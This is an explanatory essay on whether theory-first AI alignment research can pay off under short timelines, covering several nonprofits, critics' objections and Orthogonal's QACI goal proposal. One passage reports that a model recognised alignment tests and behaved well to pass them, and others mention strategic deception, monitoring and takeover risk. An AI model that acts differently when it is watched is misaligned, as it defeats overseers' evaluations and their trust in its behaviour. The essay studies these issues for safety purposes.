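# Arguments for theory-first alignment research under short AI timelines

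## What is theory-first alignment research, and what do short timelines mean for it?

Theory-first alignment research is a branch of AI safety in which researchers first seek a mathematical or conceptual understanding of AI systems, which they expect to lead to usable safety methods. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations they cannot test. Most alignment researchers instead work empirically, by trying a safety method on an existing model, measuring what changed and trying again.

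Since 2023 several small nonprofits have taken up theory-first work, and a much larger one, Resolution, joined them in June 2026. Some of their founders have short AI timelines, meaning they estimate that AI will reach a given level of ability within a few years. The level that most worries these founders is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. People in the field use "crunch time" for the months or years just before and during the building of AI that could cause a catastrophe. Foundational mathematics often goes decades without an application, so anyone who expects crunch time before 2030 needs to explain why they would start there.

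### What theorists want that experiments do not give them

Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told Reed (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the leading AI companies' safety plans are to train a model to have a generally good character, have models supervise themselves as they get stronger, and watch closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work. But all the evidence for it comes from models that are not superintelligent, and Irving expects a sharp change once models become more capable than the people who supervise them.

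Part of that distrust goes back to an episode at Google DeepMind around 2022. Irving's team had a model, Sparrow, that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they also trained it on poetry, it stayed polite on factual questions but readily wrote horrible racist poems when asked for verse. One episode with an old, weak model proves little about today's models, and Irving grants that better models may generalise better. The complaint is that developers are relying on that generalisation without knowing when it fails.

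In their launch post, Resolution's founders ask for what they call a priori confidence, meaning reasons, available before anyone trains an ASI, to think that good behaviour in controlled settings will carry over to uncontrolled ones. These reasons could come from a better science of how neural networks learn, or from an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level once quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and the founders do not expect to find them. They hope to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, and then to make real training match those assumptions as closely as they can. This is much weaker than a proof that a given AI is safe, so the criticism that theorists are holding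 out for certainty does not apply to the founders.

Theory-first groups also run experiments, and some run a great many. Jesse Hoogland, director of the nonprofit Timaeus, said in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024) that its staff spend their time training and measuring lots of models. A theory-first team starts from an account of what the system is doing and uses experiments to test it, whereas an empirical team starts from a behaviour it wants to fix.

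Few researchers work on theory. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 full-time workers improve models' behaviour by adjusting their outputs, mostly in teams at the big companies. It estimates that 10 to 50 study how structure forms during training, as Timaeus does. These figures are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry.

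### The main kinds of theory

Agent foundations is the formal and conceptual study of what agents, goals and rational choice are. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that AI developers, unlike other engineers, cannot reason precisely about situations nobody has yet seen. The field aims to make that possible. Altair, in *About this wiki*, calls it "pre-paradigmatic", which in practice means that its researchers are still looking for definitions they can agree on.

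Learning theorists study why training produces the model it does and how that model will behave on new data. The most relevant learning theory here is singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of Bayesian statistics that relates what a model learns to the geometry of its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.

Computational mechanics came out of the physics of chaos. Its central problem is how much of the past a system must track to predict the future as well as possible. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, so the mathematics applies fairly directly to these models.

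Researchers who work on heuristic arguments try to estimate a network's behavior from its inner workings in cases where a strict proof is infeasible. One use would be to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to show up in testing.

The last kind belongs to complexity theory, the study of what one can compute with limited resources. Researchers apply it to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In debate, the best-known method, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, and theorists try to prove under what conditions the judge will reach the right answer. Resolution's founders point out that debate is useless if its safe outcomes exist in theory but practical training never reaches them. Whether it does is a problem for learning theorists, so work on debate needs both kinds of theory.

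### The groups, and how soon their founders expected powerful AI

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are older than the groups below. Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, and it works on heuristic arguments. Much of agent foundations began at MIRI.

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit for agent foundations, in 2023. Its plan was to write an AI's goal entirely in mathematics, leaving no human concepts for the AI to reinterpret as it learned, and then to design an AI that would pursue that goal. In the announcement, Leake expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment within short timelines (months to years)", which is a forecast about research rather than about AI. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, published on 5 May 2023, addresses AI timelines and says they "seem too short" for governance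 to make much difference, beyond buying a few years at most. Neither text gives a date, but Leake was plainly planning for one before 2040.

Timaeus followed in October 2023, with a team of four and $145,000. The podcast episode *Embryology of AI*, from The Cognitive Revolution, introduces Hoogland and Daniel Murfet as its founders. Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had proposed applying SLT to alignment, and according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* he left academia in early 2025 to direct the group's research. In a review of its 2024 work, Timaeus wrote that progress in AI was accelerating, that 2025 would probably be a "pivotal year", and that it had spread its research so as to pay off across a range of timelines. The review doesn't predict when advanced AI would arrive, but its "longer term" begins at two years, which suggests a short planning horizon.

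Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, founded Simplex in 2024 to apply computational mechanics to neural networks. Both gave up academic careers for it, and Riechers turned down a tenure-track post. In Filan's interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Riechers spoke of feeling "very unsettled" by what AI could already do and of a moral duty to act once the research began to work. At the end of Simplex's first year, Shai wrote in *Some personal reflections on the last year, and some thoughts for next* that every new AI capability shocked him, "Every. Single. Time." Both were alarmed, but neither remark is a forecast. In conversation with Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, Riechers described the split between people who think present methods will fall short of superhuman AI and people who find the opposite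 obvious, and did not take a side. The founders' funding proposal on the grant site Manifund has a two-year research plan, which shows only how long they meant to work before taking stock.

Dovetail is a smaller agent foundations group led by Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, and Alfred Harwood. By 2025 it had a grant from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and was advertising a ten-week fellowship for mathematicians (Dovetail, 2025). Its members hope to turn the informal arguments for AI catastrophe into theorems, and to find general properties of an AI's design that distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* describes the risk as "urgent" but gives no timeline.

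Resolution, which launched as Sequent, brought together researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, where Irving had been chief scientist. Its portfolio is meant to cover several of the kinds of theory above. Its founders are the most explicit about timelines. They open their post by saying that ASI "may be developed in the next few years", and by short timelines they mean two to three years. On 29 June 2026, Irving gave Reed the same figure for full-blown superintelligence, though he readily allowed that it could take 10 to 20 years and hoped that it would.

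Two of the five groups, Orthogonal and Resolution, started with something like a stated forecast. Timaeus founders Hoogland and Murfet are also on Resolution's founding team, which links them to a forecast, but one from 2026 rather than from the year they started Timaeus. Simplex and Dovetail expressed urgency without giving a forecast. This difference affects how to interpret their choice of work. Someone who chose theory while expecting ASI in three years must believe that theory can produce useful results by then, or that it is worth doing despite slim odds, whereas someone who is worried but has no date in mind may simply be doing the research they think most important.

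Not everyone at Resolution holds the first of those beliefs. Jeremy Gillen, one of the five researchers on its new agent foundations team, doubts that the team's research, or most other AI safety work, will help much if ASI arrives soon. Gillen generally ranks efforts to delay or stop the race to superintelligence above technical research, but still does the research because he sees value in making gradual progress on what people will need to know.

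### How much time is left, and what has to fit into it

Forecasts from 2026 differ enough to change the answer. On 2 July, three days after Irving's interview, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord said on the same podcast that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). He also said that AI systems improving their own successors will probably not set off a runaway acceleration, though he still finds one credible. The heads of AI companies lean towards Irving's view. The dates that Arb Research collected from them in 2025 for the full automation of AI research included mid-2027, March 2028 and a range from 2028 to 2035. A commenter on the forum post *Broad Timelines* put the chance of reaching that milestone at maybe 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

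These people are not all forecasting the same event. Full automation of AI research would presumably come before superintelligence, perhaps well before, and "general intelligence" has no settled meaning. Still, anyone who takes the full range of forecasts seriously has to plan for timelines of both three and fifteen years.

Whether theory can matter within a given span is a question of addition. For a theoretical result to make a dangerous system safer, the following has to hold:

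research time + engineering time + adoption lag ≤ time left

Research time is the time needed to get a result worth using. Engineering time is the time needed to turn that result into a method that works on the largest models. Adoption lag is the delay between having the method and a company using it to train or check a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. The time left ends when developers can no longer change what they are building, which may be some time before ASI.

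If engineering and adoption each take a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, Irving's three-year timeline leaves one year for theory. A two-year timeline requires the theory to be finished already, while a fifteen-year timeline leaves thirteen years for it. The stages can overlap in practice, which gives theorists more time. Nobody knows how much time is left, so whether a programme will finish soon enough is a matter of odds. On the commenter's numbers, a programme that needs five years from start to adoption has about an even chance of finishing before AI takes over AI research.

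The record so far gives some idea of how long theory-first work takes. Timaeus began by checking SLT's predictions on small models, then scaled its measurements to models with billions of parameters, then looked for safety uses, roughly in that order. In 2024, Hoogland spoke of handing techniques to the AI companies "at some future date". Timaeus was two years and eight months old when Resolution launched, about as long as Irving thinks remains. Resolution's founders, several of them from Timaeus, wrote at the time that no theory nonprofit had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale, and they called the difficulty of doing so in two or three years "immense". Their assessment deserves some weight because they had reason to present the approach favorably.

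The right-hand side can move too. Irving wants governments to slow AI development now, and Leake hoped in 2023 that if AI companies held back their systems to buy time, Orthogonal's would be the research they were buying it for. But a theorist cannot count on a slowdown, and most of the case for theory does without one. It consists of five replies to the charge that the sum comes out too large:

1. A small group might solve the central problem, or show that some obstacle blocks it, within a few years.
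2. Since nobody knows how much time is left, some people should do the work that pays off only if there is a lot.
3. Human theorists need not finish, because AI researchers could take over half-built theory and complete it during crunch time.
4. Theory helps people tell real progress from false in research that AI systems carry out, and so lets them automate more of it.
5. Incomplete theory can still yield tools that are ready before the most dangerous systems arrive.

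## Why do critics say that theory cannot pay off in time?

Critics make four objections. The first is that foundational fields mature slowly. The second is that once a field produces a result, engineers have to turn it into a method and a company has to adopt it. These two objections matter most when time is short, because both add to the time before theory can be used. The third is that theorists who work apart from current models get little feedback when they go wrong, which would be a problem even with decades to spare. The fourth is that the same people could be doing work that produces benefits sooner, so a theory could be a poor use of their time even if it arrived on time.

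### Foundational fields mature slowly

In a LessWrong reply to *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), by johnswentworth, the commenter jacob_cannell argued that as a technology matures, contributions shift from abstract work by scientists to practical work by engineers. When the Wright brothers began testing flyers, others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before, and a new theorist could no longer influence the machine. On this view, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less than ten years away, researchers have already done most of the theory behind it, and someone starting a career that will produce nothing for five years is starting too late. For timelines under five years, jacob_cannell advised becoming more of an engineer.

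Aviation is a less clear example. Between 1902 and 1906, about when the Wright brothers first flew, mathematicians learned to calculate the lift of a wing, but the brothers relied on measurements from their own wind tunnel. Engineers later used the theory to design better aircraft. That sequence would not help Resolution's founders, because they want reasons for confidence before anyone trains the first ASI.

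The objection's strength depends on the kind of theory. It applies most to agent foundations, whose researchers are still looking for shared definitions. Even Vladimir_Nesov (2025), who defends such work in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, allows that it may have "no hope at all of becoming practical for decades" if only humans do it, and MIRI has since changed course. The objection applies less to Timaeus and Simplex, which borrowed theories that were already mature. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe had published the main results of SLT by 2009, and physicists had worked on computational mechanics since the 1980s. The remaining work, which is still slow, is to find out whether the mathematics describes neural networks and whether anyone can use it to make them safer.

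### A finished result still has to reach a frontier model

In the 2022 post, johnswentworth estimated that it would take about 18 months to implement the best alignment idea available at any given time, run basic tests on it and deploy it. That covers both engineering time and adoption lag. On a three-year timeline it leaves this much for the research itself:

36 months − 18 months = 18 months

Irving gave the three-year figure at the end of June 2026, so a theorist who takes it literally needs a usable result by about the end of 2027. Under the founders' shorter estimate of two years, the deadline would be the end of 2026, six months after Resolution launched.

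The 18 months is a rule of thumb from ordinary software projects, which johnswentworth thinks run longer only when the managers are incompetent or the engineers hit an unsolved research problem. It also includes extra time to correct for the usual optimism about schedules. Without that extra time, the guess was under six months, which would move the deadline to the end of 2028.

For theory, even the padded figure may be too low, because it assumes an idea that engineers can already build. A theorem about debate is not yet such an idea if real training violates its assumptions, and making training satisfy them is the kind of unsolved problem for which the rule fails. The figure also leaves out the time needed to persuade a company. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) imagined a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and promises to carry out any safety plan that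 delays it by no more than three months. A theory that required a new way of training would probably cause a longer delay. Coding agents shorten the engineering, but they don't limit how long a company takes to decide.

Johnswentworth used the 18 months to argue for long-term research. If dangerous AI is further off than that, there will be time to implement a better idea than today's, so researchers should spend the interval improving their foundational understanding, whether by theory or by experiment. This works if foundational research produces usable results along the way, so that there is something new to implement whenever the deadline comes. Another commenter, sudo, doubted that it always does, and gave work on defining agency as an example that takes a long time to become useful. Johnswentworth called this a crux and answered that the progress that matters comes from problems shared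 by many approaches, and that progress on any of them opens up new strategies. If sudo is right about a given programme, 18 months of research may produce nothing to implement.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), finds it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. It therefore calls for an "anytime" approach, meaning one whose safety measures the company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them, and concentrates on measures that fit easily into the current training pipeline. It acknowledges that some other approaches could give more general theoretical guarantees, but they might not be ready in time.

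By their own account, this focus excludes agent foundations, the science of deep learning, and the application of formal methods to AI. The science of deep learning would include most of Timaeus's and Simplex's work. Orthogonal's plan to design a new kind of AI around a mathematical goal is even further from the focus, since it would replace the pipeline. Debate fits the focus because a developer can train existing models to criticise each other's answers, so proofs about when debate works could improve a method already in the plan.

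Shah and colleagues think the research they leave out is worth funding as a set of longer-term bets. They defend the anytime criterion only as a focus for the main safety approach of a company that builds frontier models, so a nonprofit that works on theory could accept both views.

### Theorists get little correction from current models

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2023, before joining OpenAI's alignment team. He complained that many alignment researchers were doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models. He saw ARC's work on heuristic arguments as an attempt to solve alignment with over-elaborate proofs, when nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often through crude tricks. He expected alignment to progress the same way. He also thought the AI companies' plan was embarrassing as a first choice. He wanted researchers to think conceptually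 about which methods might still work on superhuman models, then test those methods on current ones.

His description of the field is out of date. Most alignment researchers now work on existing models, and Timaeus's approach is close to the mixture he asked for.

A better recent example of the problem comes from interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, describes how the team there spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These tools break a network's internal activity into many components, few of them active at once, in the hope that people can understand each one. The team judged its progress by how accurately the components reconstructed the original activity at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but it was unclear how useful the improvement was.

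The researchers learned far more from concrete tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Using sparse autoencoders to make models unlearn things also went poorly, though they did help people discover things they had not thought to look for. The team cut back its research on them. Its members now say that researchers easily fool themselves without concrete tasks, and they distrust long-term bets that have no milestones. They would hold this view even if AGI were 20 years away, so the objection to theory would still apply under longer timelines.

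This criticism does not apply equally to all theory, however. Sparse autoencoders came out of experimental work, so the problem there was how progress was measured, not too much theory. The team also counts testing a falsifiable prediction on a model as a proper task, and Timaeus and Simplex can make such predictions. Agent foundations researchers mostly can't yet. Proofs can expose their mistakes, but a valid theorem can still rest on a useless definition of an agent. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a similar distinction between research that people can check by experiment or formal methods and the remaining "conceptual" research.

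Feedback from experiments can mislead too. The Google DeepMind researchers describe a lie detector that catches only explicit plans to lie. It would do very well on a test of such plans but miss strategic deception. When today's models allow only very limited tasks, the researchers usually advise waiting for better models. That advice is hard to follow for research on superintelligence, because the models that would provide good feedback may themselves be dangerous.

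### The same people could do something with a nearer payoff

In April 2025, the LessWrong commenter Charbel-Raphaël argued that short timelines probably cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of ten. This was a reply to Vladimir_Nesov, who had argued that such research keeps its value on short timelines because AIs could take up an unfinished agenda.

He granted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher. But if only months or a few years remain, time spent on deep theory is taken from safety work on existing models or from governance, and he was highly sceptical that giving AI researchers a head start is worth more than progress in those areas. He also asked how sure anyone can be that agent foundations is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, AI systems that inherit it could entrench its mistakes. He also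 suspected motivated reasoning, because people who have invested in long-term theory would welcome an argument that it still matters.

The factor of ten is a judgement for which Charbel-Raphaël showed no calculation. Even if it is right, whether a researcher should switch to empirical work also depends on how the value of their theoretical and empirical work compared to begin with. Suppose that on a long timeline a mathematician's theoretical work would be worth 20 times her empirical work. If short timelines cut the value of the theory tenfold and don't change the value of her empirical work, the theory is still worth twice as much, and she should carry on. If it started at five times as much, it is now worth half as much, and she should switch. The starting ratio depends on the person. Someone at Timaeus who already trains models could switch quickly, whereas a pure mathematician might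 need a year, a third of Irving's timeline, to become useful.

His other worries are weaker. Bad ideas can become entrenched only if AI systems take up the agenda, and commenters on the same post dispute whether the labs would allow that. The worry about motivated reasoning is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it applies equally to company staff who conclude that their employer's approach is good enough. It also doesn't fit Gillen, who openly doubts that agent foundations will help much on short timelines.

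The opportunity-cost objection is more persuasive when critics name the alternative, as Hobbhahn did in a plan for a world with two or three years left. The plan gives priority to monitoring what models think and do, to safeguards that should hold even if a model is plotting against its developer, and to better tests and security. Simple probes, for example, which look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity, are so cheap that a company could run thousands at once, but in January 2025 Hobbhahn thought that nobody had tried very hard to make them work in practice. With jobs like that undone, he wrote, "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet". His conclusion rests partly on his plan's starting assumption that no major breakthrough will come in interpretability or scalable oversight. That assumption is sensible for a two- or three-year plan, but it isn't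 evidence that theorists will fail.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that, across timelines of 2 to 10 years, direct work against AI takeover has the most leverage at the short end, where theory has the least time to mature. Near-term work has also produced results. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their behaviour.

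### The theorists' reply

The same essay adds that alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes of more capable models. The AI companies' empirical programmes may well deliver working methods on time, but Resolution's founders think these methods are unlikely to provide a priori confidence in an ASI's alignment.

In 2025, Anthropic's alignment tests for a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, were ready on time but gave false reassurance. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests dropped to 0%. According to the Google DeepMind researchers, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed that recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

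Empirical researchers also caught the error, and did so without understanding the model deeply. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for his DeepMind team's new approach, because a simple adjustment had worked better than more complex methods. Both sides can cite the episode as support, but the correction required a trained model, and the theorists want confidence about a system that nobody has trained yet.

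Shah and colleagues deliberately leave the same gap. Their plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they defer the new risks of superintelligence to later work. They expect to close the gap by bootstrapping, in which each generation of aligned AI helps align the next, and does so better than people would. Someone who trusts bootstrapping sees much less need for human theorists now.

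The theorists' reply is strongest against the objection that theory takes time away from empirical work. An hour of empirical work is less attractive if it can't provide the confidence theorists want, although it is still the better choice if theory has a small enough chance of providing it. The reply only partly answers the objection about feedback. It explains why good results on current models are not enough, but it gives theorists no better way to find their own mistakes. It doesn't answer the objections that theory matures slowly and takes time to be adopted, because the failings of experiments don't make theory any faster.

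## Could a small theory group solve alignment, or expose an obstacle to it, within a few years?

If a theory group solved alignment within a few years, it would answer the objection that theory matures too slowly. Orthogonal set out to do this in 2023, when Leake hoped for significant progress in "months to years". Other theorists aim more modestly to show that the problem is still unsolved, which would give companies or governments a reason to stop.

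### Reasoning backward from a world that survives

In Leake's method, backchaining, researchers start with an at least remotely plausible story of how the world survives advanced AI, then work out what someone would have to build for the story to come true. Orthogonal argued that this saves time, because researchers who skip the step spend it on questions that don't need answers, such as what shape human values have or what GPT-4 wants. But backchaining saves time only if the story is right about what matters, and one reader replied that these were exactly the questions worth asking, since the danger comes from minds that want things.

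That story led to Orthogonal's two-part plan, a mathematical goal and an AI to pursue it. The goal would have to make a computer with unlimited computing power act well. The AI would have to pursue any such goal well enough with limited computing power. Leake did not want to align existing models, which don't pursue goals coherently, and expected ordinary progress to turn them into agents whose goals nobody had chosen.

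Leake gave two answers to the objection that nobody could finish such an AI in time. The first was that once Orthogonal had a design, it might ask the large AI companies to merge with it and help, using current AI as a component. The second was "yes, we still mostly die". Leake doubted that the plan would save more than 50%, or perhaps even 10%, of possible futures, but thought it would account for most of the futures that anyone saved.

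Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 2% chance of surviving without the plan and a 6% chance with it. The plan would triple the chance of survival, even though humanity would still die in 94% of cases. A theorist who expects to fail can therefore still be right to try, but only if the same people couldn't add four percentage points or more in some other way. Leake believed they couldn't, but didn't estimate how much the alternatives would add.

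### How QACI defines a goal

Orthogonal's best candidate for the goal was the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. It works roughly as follows:

1. A computer stores a large block of data, called the question. The block needs no meaning, but it must be distinctive enough for a mathematical description of the universe to pick it out.
2. A person at the computer has a set period, perhaps a day, in which to write an answer and save it.
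3. The mathematics defines what that person would have saved if the block had contained a different text of the same length. The first such text is a request along the lines of "return a good scoring of actions".
4. The definition treats the hypothetical answer as a piece of mathematics that gives every action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1.
5. The AI takes the action that it expects to score highest.

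Nobody carries out steps 3 and 4. The AI estimates their result from what it can learn about the person and the world, much as a mathematician can estimate the size of a number without calculating it.

One day is too short to decide what a superintelligence should do, so the hypothetical person may include another query, containing their notes, in the answer. Another hypothetical version of them starts the day with those notes and can do the same, so the chain can be as long as the work requires. In effect, the AI's goal is to do whatever this person would recommend after an enormous amount of thought.

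QACI was designed so that it has to define only a file on a computer and the physical process that leads from one file to another, rather than human values, happiness or harm. Orthogonal thought this easier than telling an AI to make as many diamonds as possible, a standard test problem in agent foundations, because an AI may revise its idea of what a diamond is as it learns more physics. Orthogonal accepted the drawback that the person at the computer gains power over everyone's future.

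The main technical work is by Leake and Persson, in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. They treat possible universes as computations and give simpler ones more weight. Within each universe they look for pairs of programs, one that reads the file out of a state of the world and another that writes a different file back in. Simple, fast pairs count for more. In the simplest version, an action *a* then receives this score:

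Score(*a*) = Σ *w*(*u*) × *u*(*a*)

Here *u* stands for each scoring function the hypothetical answer might contain, and *w*(*u*) is the weight the search gives it. Leake and Persson were not sure a plain sum was right, and also considered a bargaining rule that would make it harder for some scoring functions to threaten others.

Their mathematics represents the AI as a single function that takes in a scoring function and returns an action, and they assume that someone can build it. The second half of Orthogonal's plan was therefore still missing, and the first half had gaps. A goal of this kind is safe only once the AI is capable enough to guess the answer well. Leake listed the period before that as an open problem, because a weaker AI might destroy things of value before it realised that it shouldn't.

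### What readers objected to

The most damaging objection concerned that early period. In Leake's illustration, the AI takes over the world and turns large uninhabited areas into computers so that it can work out what its user would have wanted. A reader asked why anyone should expect the AI to be careful while doing this, and added that anyone with techniques good enough to get it through this step safely has probably solved alignment already. Leake replied that the AI could guess that its user would probably dislike damage. That doesn't answer the second point, because it relies on the AI guessing well at a stage when its guesses may be poor.

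Other readers worried about the long chain of hypothetical days. A person might die in an accident or spill coffee on the keyboard, and the next version would receive nonsense. If each day has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a million days have about a 37% chance of passing without a failure. Leake proposed putting slightly different questions to 1,000 versions of the person at each step and filtering out garbled answers. This would deal with separate accidents but not with a fault that all 1,000 share. One reader suggested that someone else might build a hostile AI during the hypothetical day, which might then take over the answers. Leake could only hope that this wouldn't happen.

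Another reader wanted to see the approach work on easier problems first. Orthogonal had by then changed QACI to score actions instead of whole worlds, so that a weaker system might only give written advice. A defender added that identifying a goal that would lead to a good future if an AI pursued it is progress, even if nobody can yet train an AI to pursue it. That seems fair, but the goal's practical value still depends on finding a way to do that training.

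Orthogonal also had trouble getting its work checked. One reader complained that its formalisation post was heavy on mathematics and light on explanation, that the acronym QACI was never spelled out, and that the cryptographic signatures had no visible purpose. (The signatures tie each answer to its question.) Another reader made flash cards for the post and reported that someone had found them easier to follow than the post. Such trouble was a handicap, because theorists who cannot test their ideas on models depend on outside criticism.

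### What Orthogonal delivered

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) names two people working on QACI, Leake and Persson, and gives $55,000 as the publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. It lists one output for 2024, a post about priors, the weights an AI gives to possible worlds before it sees any evidence. In the post, which appears to be the newest on the founder's LessWrong page (under the name carado), Leake called "malignancy in the prior" a strong crux of designing a goal. So a year after its launch, Orthogonal was still working on the foundations of the first half of its plan.

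It is unclear whether Orthogonal is still active, since neither a later result nor a notice of closure has come to light publicly. According to Orthogonal's *The QACI alignment plan*, the group publishes mainly on its own website and discusses its work on Discord, so inactivity on LessWrong doesn't prove that it stopped. It may also have unpublished work. At the launch, Leake called unlisted posts a reasonable default because some findings could help people build more powerful AI. Progress on the missing half of the plan would be especially likely to do so.

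By December 2026, three years and eight months after its launch, Orthogonal had not publicly solved alignment or shown how to build the AI it needed. The hope of doing so in "months to years" has failed, on any reading of that phrase that fits a three-year timeline. This is only weak evidence about what a larger group could do, because a couple of people with $55,000 were always unlikely to succeed.

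### MIRI drew the opposite conclusion

Leake wrote in 2023 that Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's model of AI risk. Within a year, MIRI had given up technical research as its main work. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development "for a very long time". Its new priorities were public communication and policy, although it still supported some technical research. In its January statement, MIRI (2024) had found a "glimmer of hope" in how much more seriously policymakers were discussing extinction after ChatGPT's release.

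MIRI's position then hardened. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) said MIRI's objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that without an international effort to suspend frontier research, an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely". MIRI still held this position in June 2026, when its *Announcing* (2026) reported six new papers by its governance team and a sample treaty intended to show that a global halt is possible.

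Both groups thought that alignment was very hard and that time was short, but they disagreed about how much time governments could add. Orthogonal expected a few years at most, and feared that warnings would impress some governments enough to make them join the race. If a halt adds two years to Irving's three, theorists still have only five years to finish their work and get it adopted. A halt that added decades would matter more than almost any theorem, and would help theorists too.

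Neither route has worked so far. Governments have not agreed to a halt, and a sample treaty sets out what they could sign but is not evidence that they would. Still, MIRI's decision counts against the hope of a quick solution, because its staff knew agent foundations well. Leake's position may be close to theirs. In an undated comment, Leake hoped that, with so little time left, persuading the current heads of the major AI companies might be enough to gain most of the time needed. In *Orthogonal*, Leake also spoke favourably of donating to groups like PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt.

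### Theory as evidence of danger

Someone who wants a halt needs to persuade others that alignment is unsolved, and theorists might be able to help. Dovetail observes that the case for existential risk currently rests on conceptual arguments. These arguments give little precise guidance on how to proceed safely, beyond not proceeding at all, and many machine-learning engineers do not accept them. Dovetail thinks that replacing the arguments with theorems could help rival developers coordinate and make regulation seem more legitimate.

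Dovetail's search for what makes a design safe relies on three assumptions. The first is that safety depends largely on general properties of a design, such as how strongly the system optimises and whether it does so only within a limited domain. The second is that mathematics is an efficient way to understand those properties, and the third is that the conclusions will apply to the systems companies build. The third looks the most doubtful on a short timeline, because companies are already committed to a way of building AI and may not be able to change it quickly.

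In a correction to Dovetail's entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Altair wrote that the group's work was meant to make the problems it addresses clear enough for other people to avoid, postpone or solve, and was not intended to solve most of them itself. Altair said the group had about two full-time staff in 2024 and described its output as mostly exposition.

Resolution wants to solve alignment, but it also intends to publish any obstacles it finds in theory or experiments. This is one reason its founders are staying outside the AI companies. "We might need to yell," Resolution explains, and outsiders can be louder. But Resolution also hopes to use the companies' newest models, some of which are not widely available, and public criticism could put that access at risk.

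### Whether bad news could arrive sooner

A negative result about a single method could come quickly, because one good counterexample is enough. Critics of QACI found serious difficulties without building anything. Theorists might likewise prove that, under certain conditions, training by debate never reaches the safe outcome. But a developer can respond by changing the method or arguing that its own training does not meet those conditions.

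A general result, such as a proof that every AI with certain properties is dangerous, would be harder to dismiss but also much harder to obtain, because it would require agreed definitions that agent foundations still lacks. A group without the concepts to design a safe agent may also lack those needed to prove that nobody can design one. The small nonprofit ALTER (2025) describes a paper arguing that philosophers should take alignment seriously as a problem that may be fundamentally unsolvable, but that argument is well short of a proof.

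Simply failing to find a solution would say little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is solvable, and that if it is, a small group has a 5% chance of solving it within three years. If the group then fails, the chance that alignment is solvable should fall only to about 49%:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.49

Resolution would therefore need specific obstacles to point to, and a report that it had tried and got nowhere would not be enough.

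Unlike a solution, the discovery of an obstacle wouldn't have to be engineered into a frontier model, but someone would have to act on it. If one company stops, its rivals can carry on, so the decision falls to governments, mainly the major powers that Duleba wants to persuade. They would have to agree on something like the proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses of AI. Negotiating that agreement could easily take longer than engineering a solution into a frontier model.

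Getting the attention of people in the industry may be easier than changing what they do. In the month Resolution launched, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put its founders' warning that "alignment is not on track" in the headline of *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026). We can still only guess whether a theorem would change what such people do. MIRI began calling for a halt without one. A theorem would probably have the most influence on engineers who reject the informal arguments, while politicians would have to rely on experts to tell them whether its assumptions hold for real systems.

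## Does spreading bets across timelines justify foundational work?

A theorist who doubts that anyone will solve alignment soon can still defend theory as one part of a portfolio. People in the field use "portfolio" for two different arguments. The first is that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, so some researchers should do work that is useful only if the AI arrives late. The second is that the deadline is short and any given project will probably fail, so a group should run many projects at once and hope that one succeeds.

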